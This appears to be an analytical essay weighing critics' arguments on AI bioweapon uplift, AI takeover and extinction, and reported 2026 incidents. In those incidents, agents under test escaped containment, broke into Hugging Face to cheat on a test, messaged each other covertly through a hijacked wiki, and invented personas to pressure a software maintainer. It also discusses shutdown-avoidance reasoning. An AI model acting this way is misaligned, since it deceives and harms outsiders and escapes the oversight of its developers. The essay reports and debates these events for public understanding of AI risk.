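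Anthropic's judgments about its own models have been more alarming. In 2025 people who used its model in a company trial scored 2.53 times as high as people without it, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, and the company brought in stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. It now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with existing weapons and a higher one for help with new weapons, which is roughly the NTI's distinction. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

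A threshold of this kind reflects a company's opinion about what its product might do, not a measurement of how many people could carry out an attack, and the company has good reason to be cautious when it can't rule out a disaster. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic also said in September that it had blocked malicious users from doing research that could have led to biological weapons. If so, some people already have the intent, though outsiders can't tell how far those users would have got.

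### A human attacker, but evidence from companies

One explanation for the division is that critics accept a risk when it involves a person using AI to do harm. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan, who list biology alongside military AI, and it fits what the critics said about drones and police surveillance. But it can't explain why Khlaaf, West and Whittaker took seriously the risk from an officer with a list of targets but not the risk from a terrorist with a chatbot, since both involve a person using AI.

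The doubters may distrust the evidence because so much of it comes from AI companies. In AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called it dubious that AI companies are especially good at forecasting the risks of their own products. Her suspicion is reasonable, because outsiders can't repeat most company trials and a company that calls its model dangerously capable is also advertising it.

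Yet the evidence from companies is mixed. OpenAI's study found no significant uplift, and neither did the trial by Hong and colleagues, even though an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Skeptics have commercial ties too. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* has thirteen authors, four of whom worked for Cohere or Mistral, which sell language models and would have to pay for extra tests. And critics didn't dismiss Amodei's warning about surveillance as fiction, even though he was an interested party there too.

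Distrust of AI companies probably matters most where only the companies can supply the missing facts. Outsiders can read a leaked police bulletin from Xinjiang or count the dead in Gaza, but they have not seen an AI-assisted biological attack or most of the tests meant to predict one. A critic who starts from documented victims, as Khlaaf does, will rank biological attack near the bottom of AI risks. Kapoor and Narayanan start from particular dangers and ask what would reduce them, so they can support precautions while it remains uncertain how much AI would help an attacker.

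Screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop an attacker whether he learned his methods from Claude or from a textbook, so it would be useful even if AI gave attackers no additional help. Signatories of a 2026 open letter, cited in *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), want to make it mandatory. Filters on the models themselves are harder to get right, because information used to make a vaccine can also help "create a bioweapon", as a Google DeepMind researcher put it in Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026). The US government has sharply cut its budget requests for biodefence and lost several senior biosecurity officials, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

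## Takeover and extinction: the arguments for rejecting them and the replies

In the risks described so far, a person either wants to kill people or trusts a machine that makes mistakes. In a takeover, the machine itself is the opponent, and most of the critics don't believe in this risk. Yann LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI taking over the world is "just science fiction" (Park 2026, *Yann LeCun: 'AI Domination of Humanity Is Science Fiction'*, iNews24). Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and now teaches at Stanford, called the idea of machines rising up "complete and absolute nonsense" (Lehmann 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*). Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, said that "superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost everything, is a science-fiction term (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan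 on AI*). The psychologist Steven Pinker stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous" (Pinker 2026, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*).

These four are technical skeptics. AI ethics critics such as Gebru more often object to the effects of talking about extinction, so most of the direct arguments against takeover come from the skeptics. Their arguments address different steps of the case for takeover, and some are much better than others.

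### The argument in five premises

Safety researchers have put the case in several ways, but nearly all of them rely on five premises:

1. People will build AI systems far more capable than humans.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
3. The systems will seek power as a means to those goals.
4. People will be unable to stop them.
5. Humanity will then die out, or lose control of its future for good.

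Many people base the first premise on the idea of an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Vold and Harris add in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021) that a much narrower program might start this process if it were good at improving itself. They also note that some researchers think AI could gain a decisive advantage over humans without an explosion.

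Two arguments support the second premise. First, people find it hard to specify what they want, like King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Second, an intelligent system won't necessarily have good goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence and its goals are logically independent.

Premise 3 is the least intuitive. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any final goal gives a system reason to pursue the same few intermediate goals: to keep running, keep its present goals, acquire resources and become more capable. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. A system with the goal of curing cancer and one with the goal of winning at chess would both do better with more computers and fail if someone switched them off. This is true even if neither has power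 as a final goal.

If such a system plans better than its operators, it may foresee and prevent their attempts to switch it off, which gives premise 4. People would then no longer control their own future, and their survival would depend on whether the system had a use for them, or for the land and energy they need.

Vold and Harris draw only the weak conclusion that it is possible to build AI that threatens humanity's existence. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) draw a much stronger one in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned of AI takeover for many years. They say that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Anyone who says that AI will probably kill everyone has to show that each premise is likely, and it is reasonable to accept the weak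 conclusion while rejecting the strong one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI defend the strong version of the extinction argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A review in Lawfare found the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

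### Intelligence as a single quantity

Pinker mainly disputes premise 1. He objects that people who fear doom treat intelligence as an amount of power, which rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. He adds that however fast a system thinks, it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

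Scott Alexander (2026) replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his argument doesn't require anything so grand. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. He expects the improvement to level off eventually, but says nobody has a good reason to think it will do so just below human intelligence.

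Alexander has the better record here. In 2022, when GPT-3 struggled to add one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes, and in 2023 he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem. Alexander also cites studies of humans, rats and primates in which individuals that do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. He finds the same pattern in AI: the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts. That may simply be because companies give each new generation more data and computing power for everything at once.

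Pinker's point about experiments still holds. A model can find a proof by reasoning, and a computer can check it, but reasoning alone can't establish whether a new virus spreads between people. Greater intelligence also doesn't make cells grow faster. Premise 1 therefore looks strong for mathematics and programming but less certain for any factory or laboratory work a takeover would require.

LeCun similarly said in Seoul that today's AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. The software exception is awkward for his argument, because a machine could write software to break into other computers or help design its successor. He also expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, rather than an all-powerful system to appear suddenly. If he is right, people will have more time to notice trouble,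 which counts against premise 4, though AI could still overtake them slowly.

Some researchers have doubted that an intelligence explosion would get very far. Yoshua Bengio speculated in 2015 that a "wall of complexity" might limit every kind of mind, and the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that each improvement might take more effort than the last. Vold and Harris answer that a defender of the argument needs at least some chance that these obstacles will be absent. Some chance is enough to support the weak conclusion, but not MIRI's.

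*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. It argues that this definition assumes their conclusion, because any very intelligent system then counts as something that reshapes the world. That is a fair criticism of the definition, but AI companies are deliberately building systems that act, so a better definition wouldn't remove the danger. Even Kaplan, who compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, makes an exception for AI agents.

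### Machines without a survival instinct

LeCun's best-known objection is to premise 3. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans have both, they argued, because their ancestors competed to survive and reproduce. AI didn't evolve that way, so it has no survival instinct unless someone builds one in. Pinker has mocked the idea that an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination" (a line readers discuss in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*). Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) likewise treats stories of machines with a will to survive as better evidence about people than about language models.

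Those readers complained that Pinker had missed the argument. They had a point, because instrumental convergence doesn't involve lust or instinct. Stuart Russell explained this to LeCun in a public exchange on Facebook in 2019. He imagined a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human who might switch it off, and a button that lets the robot switch off the human.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the human will switch the robot off before it returns. The robot will fetch the coffee 95 percent of the time if it ignores the button, and every time if it presses the button first. A robot that picks the plan most likely to succeed will press the button, even though it feels no fear or hatred and has no wish to rule anyone.

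LeCun replied that competent designers would add safeguards to the robot's objective and correct it when it misbehaved. In the example, they might penalize pressing the button by a tenth of the coffee's value. Pressing it would then yield 0.9 coffees and not pressing it 0.95, so the robot would leave it alone. This works for the button, but the robot might lock the kitchen door instead, and the designers would have to anticipate that too. A system much cleverer than the designers could probably find more such tricks than they could foresee.

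Still, Russell's example may support his argument better than real machines would. His robot has one goal, knows exactly what will happen and spares no effort. A trained language model may have many weak and conflicting tendencies, and conquering the world is a slow and risky way to achieve a small goal like getting a cup of coffee. Instrumental convergence is most worrying for systems with large, open-ended goals, such as making a company as profitable as possible over several years. Companies might well want such systems, but nobody has shown that every capable system must have goals of this kind.

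LeCun's more recent comments give his opponents some support for premise 2. In 2026, AI agents escaped from the closed environments in which OpenAI was testing them. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed badly designed containment and thought better engineering could have prevented the escapes. He may be right about that, but, as with Midas's wish, following instructions exactly can still lead to results that the person giving them never wanted. An agent that does this is a small example of premise 2, even if it has no survival instinct.

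Melanie Mitchell rejects premise 2 more directly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which she said she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as that killing all humans is wrong. The usual reply is that a system could understand a value without caring about it, as a con man understands what his victims value. But the orthogonality thesis is only the claim that intelligence and bad goals can go together, not an estimate of how often they will. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing and then to be helpful, so Mitchell could be right about the systems people are likely to build even if the thesis is true.

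The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a subtler problem in 2022, arguing that premises 1 and 2 use "intelligence" in two different senses. In their view, a system that outdoes humans at everything should also be able to reflect on whether its goals are worth having, whereas the orthogonality thesis makes sense only for a system that is good at reaching whatever goal it has. This objection may be easy to answer. A system could reflect on its goals and still decide to keep them, since it would have to judge them by the values it already has.

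### Chances to intervene

Someone can accept the first three premises and still expect people to stop the machine. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker's advice on a malevolent and tamperproof doomsday computer was "don't build one". In 2016, Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and switch the computers off. He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, though he was referring to human misuse.

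Richards and colleagues give the fullest version of this objection, which relies on "natural checkpoints." They argued that a rogue AI should want to keep people alive because it would need them to keep it running, much as humans need plants for oxygen. People would lose this protection only if they automated the whole economy.

Swoboda and colleagues turn this into a formal argument with five checkpoints. People can decline to build a superintelligent system. If they do build one, they can keep control of the resources it needs, avoid fully automating the economy, deny it weapons of mass destruction, and switch it off when it becomes dangerous.

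They don't think much of the last four. A superintelligent system could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places. It could also become so important to power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage. They find the first checkpoint more promising, but it would work only if developers could tell that they were about to build something dangerous and if everyone then agreed to stop. Researchers often can't predict a new model's abilities. And when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, not one leading laboratory stopped. (Risto Uuk, one of the seven co-authors, works for the institute.)

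The evidence about the pause is strong. The case against the later checkpoints is weaker than it looks, because it takes premise 1 for granted. It defines a superintelligent system as one that greatly exceeds humans at nearly everything, including persuasion and planning, so humans would lose a contest with it almost by definition. Pinker and LeCun doubt that anything like it will exist. If AI improves unevenly, companies may first build systems that try to escape but are bad at it, and each failed attempt would warn their operators. But a warning helps only if the company is willing to give up a profitable product.

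### Fixing the people instead

Maréchal's remark that "the problem here is people" belongs to a second argument that Swoboda and colleagues examine, the argument from human frailty. In their reconstruction, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human weaknesses such as carelessness, greed and malice, so people can reduce the threat by guarding against those weaknesses. Society has good reasons to do that anyway, and there is therefore little need to spend much on superintelligence scenarios.

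This objection is to the inference that the danger calls for a special research programme. It doesn't refute any of the five premises, since a developer's carelessness might be what makes premise 2 true.

Swoboda and colleagues argue that the first step is either false or empty. Several teams might each publish a discovery that is harmless alone but dangerous in combination with the others, without anybody having been especially foolish. A defender can call the lack of coordination a human weakness too, but then every accident with any technology comes from human weakness, and the claim gives no guidance. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the last step, because finding out which weaknesses matter most requires studying how a disaster would unfold. And if superintelligence is dangerous, humanity may get only one chance to handle it, so it couldn't learn from its mistakes in the usual way.

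They do accept that guarding against ordinary human failings would prevent many serious harms from AI. That is a large concession, since critics mostly want rules on training data, testing and corporate liability. But a rule against careless deployment does little good if nobody knows how to test whether a system is hiding its abilities, and people who take premises 2 and 3 seriously are the most likely to work on such a test.

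The third argument they examine, the distraction argument, is that focusing on existential risk takes attention and resources from present harms. They find it largely unsupported. Even if it were sound, it would affect what people should talk about but not how likely a takeover is.

### How would everyone die?

Gary Marcus focuses on premise 5. After Coxon told the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years, Marcus responded on 10 September 2026 with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, which told Cooper not to worry about that particular scenario (Marcus, 2026). Even if machines were superintelligent, were trying to take over and could not be unplugged, he argues, someone would still have to explain how motive and superintelligence together lead to every human's death. Marcus says he has never seen anyone in the safety community answer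 this "with nuance and sophistication". He adds that people in that community implicitly imagine a war between humans and machines but know nothing about how wars work.

He grants a good deal along the way. He thinks AI is already doing harm and will presumably become superintelligent one day, though he doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over now or will be soon. He defends Coxon against personal smears. He also calls the growing power of the AI companies highly dangerous, and blames people who warn of doom for helping to enrich them. A few weeks later he predicted that AI would cost lives, as reported by Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. His advice on Yudkowsky and Soares's book was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss", in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*

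Marcus calls the book the best attempt he has seen, but finds its account of the extinction itself weak. Another well-known attempt is *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In one of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the land with factories and solar panels until people get in its way. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, then triggers them with a chemical spray once nearly everybody is infected. Drones hunt down the survivors. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens with this passage under the heading "Really? Really?"

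Shahin Kaveh, a physicist who writes science fiction, made the objection in more detail in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026). He assumes that superintelligence is possible and might have bad goals, but complains that other writers spend tens of thousands of words on those two points and only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing itself. He argues that Consensus-1 would have to haul a vast amount of material around the world to build its factories, which takes time however clever the planner is. It would also have to prepare a simultaneous attack on every continent without anyone noticing.

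Killing everyone is also much harder than killing nearly everyone. A disease that killed 99.9 percent of the world's population would leave more than eight million people alive, many in remote places and all alert to the danger.

Believers often compare a takeover to a chess game between a beginner and a grandmaster. The beginner can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move, so believers argue that it is unreasonable to demand an account of the takeover in advance. Kaveh rejects the comparison because a chessboard has no supply chains or delays. He could add that both chess players know all the rules and can see all the pieces, whereas a machine planning a war would have to discover much by trial and error, and people might catch it doing so. Still, the comparison does establish that any detailed story of extinction is bound to be improbable, so showing that *AI 2027*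 is far-fetched casts only a little doubt on extinction by some other route.

A better reply is that extinction needn't involve a war. Vold and Harris distinguish direct risks, which kill everyone, from indirect ones, which destroy the conditions people need to live, and they think AI is more likely to cause extinction indirectly. Humans have wiped out many species without meaning to, by clearing their habitat. A machine economy that kept expanding could do the same to humans by taking their farmland. This wouldn't require a plague or a surprise attack, and it could take a century. But the machines would already have to be running nearly everything, with nobody able to stop them, so this reply makes premise 5 easier to believe but depends on a stronger version of premise 4.

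Premise 5 also holds if humanity survives but loses any say in its future, which counts as an existential catastrophe too. If Marcus is right, he has ruled out only extinction. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligent AI could and would seek to dominate the world, but they disagree about whether extinction would follow.

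His objection is strongest against predictions that set a date. Coxon said that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, which leaves about four years to build the factories, weapons and drones. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, and Alexander gives no date for his. Kaveh's point about lorries and Marcus's doubts about warfare matter less over a longer period, because people may themselves have automated the lorries by then.

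### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

All of the objections so far concern a catastrophe in which a powerful AI system overwhelms humanity. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this decisive existential risk. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she contrasts it with accumulative existential risk, in which many smaller harms from AI build up and reinforce one another. These harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

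The risks Kasirzadeh combines also appear on the critics' own lists: manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Some of them could interact. If people have learned from fake videos to disbelieve official announcements, a cyberattack that cuts off electricity will do more damage, because fewer people will follow emergency instructions. A government may respond with more surveillance, and people will trust it even less. Kasirzadeh hopes this view can reconcile the two camps, since work on present harms would also be work on existential risk.

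Most objections to takeover don't apply to accumulative risk, the risk of a gradual catastrophe. Such a catastrophe requires no superintelligence and no machine with goals of its own, so LeCun's argument about survival instincts is irrelevant. Switching AI off would also help less, since no single machine is responsible and there may be no moment when the danger becomes obvious.

They can accept each of these harms, though, and still deny that the harms add up to a permanent, worldwide collapse. Societies have recovered from worse than a loss of trust. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of its people in a few years. Harms can also offset one another. For example, an economic slump caused by AI might leave companies and governments with less money to spend on the technology.

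Marcus's question is as hard to answer for gradual collapse as for takeover. Kasirzadeh can cite evidence for the early steps, but nobody has shown in detail how a damaged society becomes permanently unable to recover. A critic who accepts gradual collapse without that detail can't fairly reject takeover for lacking it, although the earlier steps in Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover argument may still be much less likely.

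The answer also depends on the meaning of "existential". Swoboda and colleagues suggest reserving the word mainly for extinction, and on that definition a critic who expects lasting tyranny or ruin hasn't accepted an existential risk. On the wider definition, which Ord uses, some critics are close to accepting one. Bender and her three co-authors listed harms in 2023 that could qualify if permanent, but haven't argued that they would be. Dori-Hacohen comes closest, because she warns about AI's part in climate change and nuclear war.

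## How critics read the escaped-agent incidents of 2026

In June 2024 Google DeepMind was looking for signs that language models might deceive people on purpose. Bender and Hanna's podcast called this search bad science and "fanfiction". Two years later OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a British government institute all reported that AI agents had attacked outsiders during tests, and that some had pretended to be people. The incidents are a useful test of the critics' judgment, because a danger that many of them had treated as fiction appeared in the companies' own reports.

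### What the agents did

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around their restrictions, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were trying to cheat on the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data, but OpenAI's customers lost nothing. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and reported it to law enforcement.

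Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped investigate the attack. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes her as saying that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. She had expected to find that only a few agents had escaped.

On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its hacking exercises had acted against real people or organisations without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* records such actions in 10 of 122 runs and attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several people online and used them to press the maintainer of a free software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no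 real-world harm. Strictly speaking, the agents hadn't escaped, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

Anthropic found four incidents in its own tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

All of these cases count as loss of control, but none came close to a takeover.

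### Misaligned models or a careless company?

Most of the AI safety community is worried that the agents tried to do this at all. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack on Hugging Face "a major warning shot". Researchers told Axios that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the safety community fears that agents will learn to hide their reasoning, which will make it harder to give them the right aims, and that incidents will become more common and more damaging.

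Security practitioners mostly thought OpenAI had skipped basic precautions. Its security team knew that agents were exploiting one of the company's internal systems but didn't add enough monitoring to catch further attacks. Jake Williams, a security specialist, called this "nothing short of negligence" in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). The law professor Kate Klonick took a similar view, writing that "they escaped because someone left the door open" (*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, 2026).

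AI ethics critics sided with the security practitioners. Khlaaf said that ordinary engineering would have prevented the incident, and that OpenAI found it convenient to credit its models with autonomy because this excused the company and made the product look powerful (AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*). Gebru was angrier. She described OpenAI as "someone using bots to exploit security vulnerabilities" and wrote that she would have expected somebody to go to prison, as reported by Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

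Gebru thought OpenAI had played down how serious the attack was. The Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter she had criticized in 2023, said something very similar. Hamza Chaudhry, who works on national security there, compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container. He said people would demand accountability and stronger guardrails from such a company rather than admire its chemistry.

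Negligence explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. It accounts for much of Anthropic's four incidents, since Claude had been told that nothing around it was real, but for less of what happened at AISI, where the agent had no barrier to get through and still chose to deceive a stranger. AISI admits that it set up some runs badly, so that the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. In its report, AISI could not yet say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test, which makes it harder to judge what the agent would knowingly do to real people.

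Missing precautions and the models' own behavior both contributed to the Hugging Face attack. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded it was a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning in much of its other work but not in these tests, which supports the charge of negligence. OpenAI says the monitoring it was using by late August, which it had improved with hindsight, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But some agents read the others' messages, judged the attack unethical and refused to take part, while others with the same opportunity carried on. Missing precautions can't explain that difference, because all the agents ran without them.

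OpenAI also found that cheating increased during training and that training then reinforced it. A critic can therefore agree that the models were misaligned and still blame the company because it trained them.

The test conditions were also unusual because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. The test therefore measured the most the models could do rather than how they normally behave, as SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* pointed out. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This is reassuring for one user, but less so for a company that runs a great many agents. If the rate fell from one run in ten to one in a thousand, a million runs would still produce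 a thousand attacks.

### "Rogue"

In his Techdirt article, Glyn Moody objects to the word "rogue", calling it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and hides the important issues. But he takes the incidents themselves seriously. He reports that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German wiki to exchange messages and impersonated its administrator, and that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months without disclosing it.

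Others draw larger conclusions from the same complaint. The critic Eryk Salvaggio thinks the AI industry reads intentions into everything its models do, and he wants lawmakers to resist this habit (Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*). Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, an Oxford student, argue that a truly general intelligence would notice when a plan had become absurd and question its instructions. The agents kept going, so Archer and Suhendra think the attack showed the limits of AI's generality (Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*).

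This isn't clearly reassuring, and Archer and Suhendra agree that AI still poses risks. A system that can break into a company is arguably worse if it can't tell when to stop. Their description also fits only some of the agents, since others did stop.

In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, collected the dismissals he received on social media. Some people told him that agents have no agency, so there was nothing to worry about. He replied that a company whose servers are under attack won't much care whether the attacker is sentient. He also thinks AI companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them. This seems right, since a dog's owner is liable for a bite whatever the dog intended, and it resolves much of the dispute over the word "agency".

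### AI as Normal Technology, before and after

The incidents put some strain on AI as Normal Technology, a framework Narayanan and Kapoor had published in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word allows for enormous effects. They meant the framework as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat AI. They called AI a tool that people can and should keep control of, and didn't think this would require drastic policies. They rejected the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species (Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*).

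Many readers found the thesis that AI is a normal technology almost too obvious to argue about. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that they had intended the weak claim that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They also explained why it was hard to find middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*.

In September 2026 they offered a middle ground between the safety community and the security practitioners. They agree with the practitioners that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they don't think thirty-year-old security practices will be enough for more capable agents, so they want more research on how to control those agents. They expect an extra dollar to do more good in control research than in alignment. They also want the law to make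 companies clearly liable for what their agents do.

They listed three mistakes. They had concentrated on what happens once many people use a model, so they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing it. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. And they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, which led them to underestimate how fast it could improve in a field such as cybersecurity.

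The second mistake seems the most important. In 2025 they expected people to stay in control without drastic measures. That forecast depends on companies doing ordinary things competently, and one of the richest AI companies in the world didn't. Richards and colleagues' "natural checkpoints" depend on the same thing.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their "continuity hypothesis", that AI's dangers would grow gradually enough for people to notice and respond, has held up. The misbehaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding what they had done and far from causing serious harm, and the public reaction was fierce. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the safety community with keeping up the pressure on companies.

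Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with safety researchers about what an escaped agent means. They write that safety researchers treat such agents as inherently catastrophic because those researchers assume an endless list of possible consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor want the consequences specified, and their own short list contains biological attack, military AI and, most urgently, cyberattack.

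### Autonomous cyberattack, a newly accepted risk

Narayanan and Kapoor consider cyberattacks special because agents can carry them out on their own. They presumably have in mind that a hacking agent needs no laboratory, materials or lorries. It can easily try thousands of times, and it usually learns at once whether an attempt worked. The practical obstacles that skeptics raise against an AI-made plague or a robot war hardly apply. They aren't certain that agents will give attackers a lasting advantage over defenders, but they think there is enough evidence to act now.

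Other technical skeptics have accepted the risk. Marcus, who doesn't expect AI to kill everybody, called the attack disconcerting and argued that the industry will slow down only if companies are liable for the harm they cause (*OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*). Jerry Kaplan puts cybersecurity among the dangers that deserve attention.

Not everyone has changed their mind. The journalist Eoin Higgins wrote three months after the attack that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents, which had followed a logical path to an outside server and had not really been "hacking" or "cheating" (Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*). The point about restrictions is fair, but running code on a stranger's servers with stolen credentials is hard to describe as anything other than hacking, even if the agents got there by a logical path.

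Sean Lawson makes a better objection. In October, Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for a cyberattack that might cut off banking, the internet, power or water, and that they expected one within six to twelve months. Lawson (2026) answers in *The Day After 2* that American officials have heard such forecasts for thirty years. In his account, the script presents catastrophe as inevitable, and journalists then treat the experts' worry as evidence for it. The poor record of these forecasts is a good reason to doubt predictions of national collapse, but it gives less reason to doubt that agents can break into companies, because they have already done so.

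### Has denial become untenable?

Writing in The Nation, a left-wing magazine, on 14 September, David Futrelle made the strongest claim about the incidents. He compared them to cockroaches, because someone who sees one in the kitchen probably has an infestation. The attack on Hugging Face was followed by the disclosures from Anthropic and Meta, then the German wiki, then RubyGems, a store of code that programmers share. Researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages there, which OpenAI called "benign". Security researchers reported raids on more than two dozen sites. Futrelle concluded that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively (Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*).

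The comparison fits OpenAI well, since outsiders kept finding cases that the company hadn't announced, but it fits Anthropic less well. Anthropic searched its records, had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found the four incidents it already knew about and nothing else as bad. That is some evidence against there being many more serious incidents at Anthropic, although the company was investigating itself with its own model.

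Futrelle also quotes Cotra's remark that the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". It is unclear what the number measures. The agents had shown that they could cooperate, persist and break into computers, but not that they could survive once people were looking for them or run a factory, which are the steps skeptics find least believable.

Kaplan took the opposite view in his October interview with Lehmann in Quillette. He called the public debate "a real clown show". He said people fear that machines will come alive, realise that humans are exploiting them and decide to wipe humanity out. He thinks the public should ignore this scenario and deal with specific, obvious, near-term risks, such as insecure computers and the question of who pays when a product does harm.

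Kaplan and Futrelle are mostly arguing about different things. Futrelle says agents aren't alive and feel nothing, so he isn't afraid of the machine uprising Kaplan describes. Kaplan wants action on cybersecurity and is warier of agents than of chatbots, and he doesn't deny what Futrelle says has become undeniable. The incidents have shown that agents can do serious things against their makers' wishes, but they haven't refuted critics who accept this and still consider extinction absurd.

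### What each side would have predicted

Almost everybody found that the incidents confirmed what they already thought, so it is worth asking what they would have expected in June 2026.

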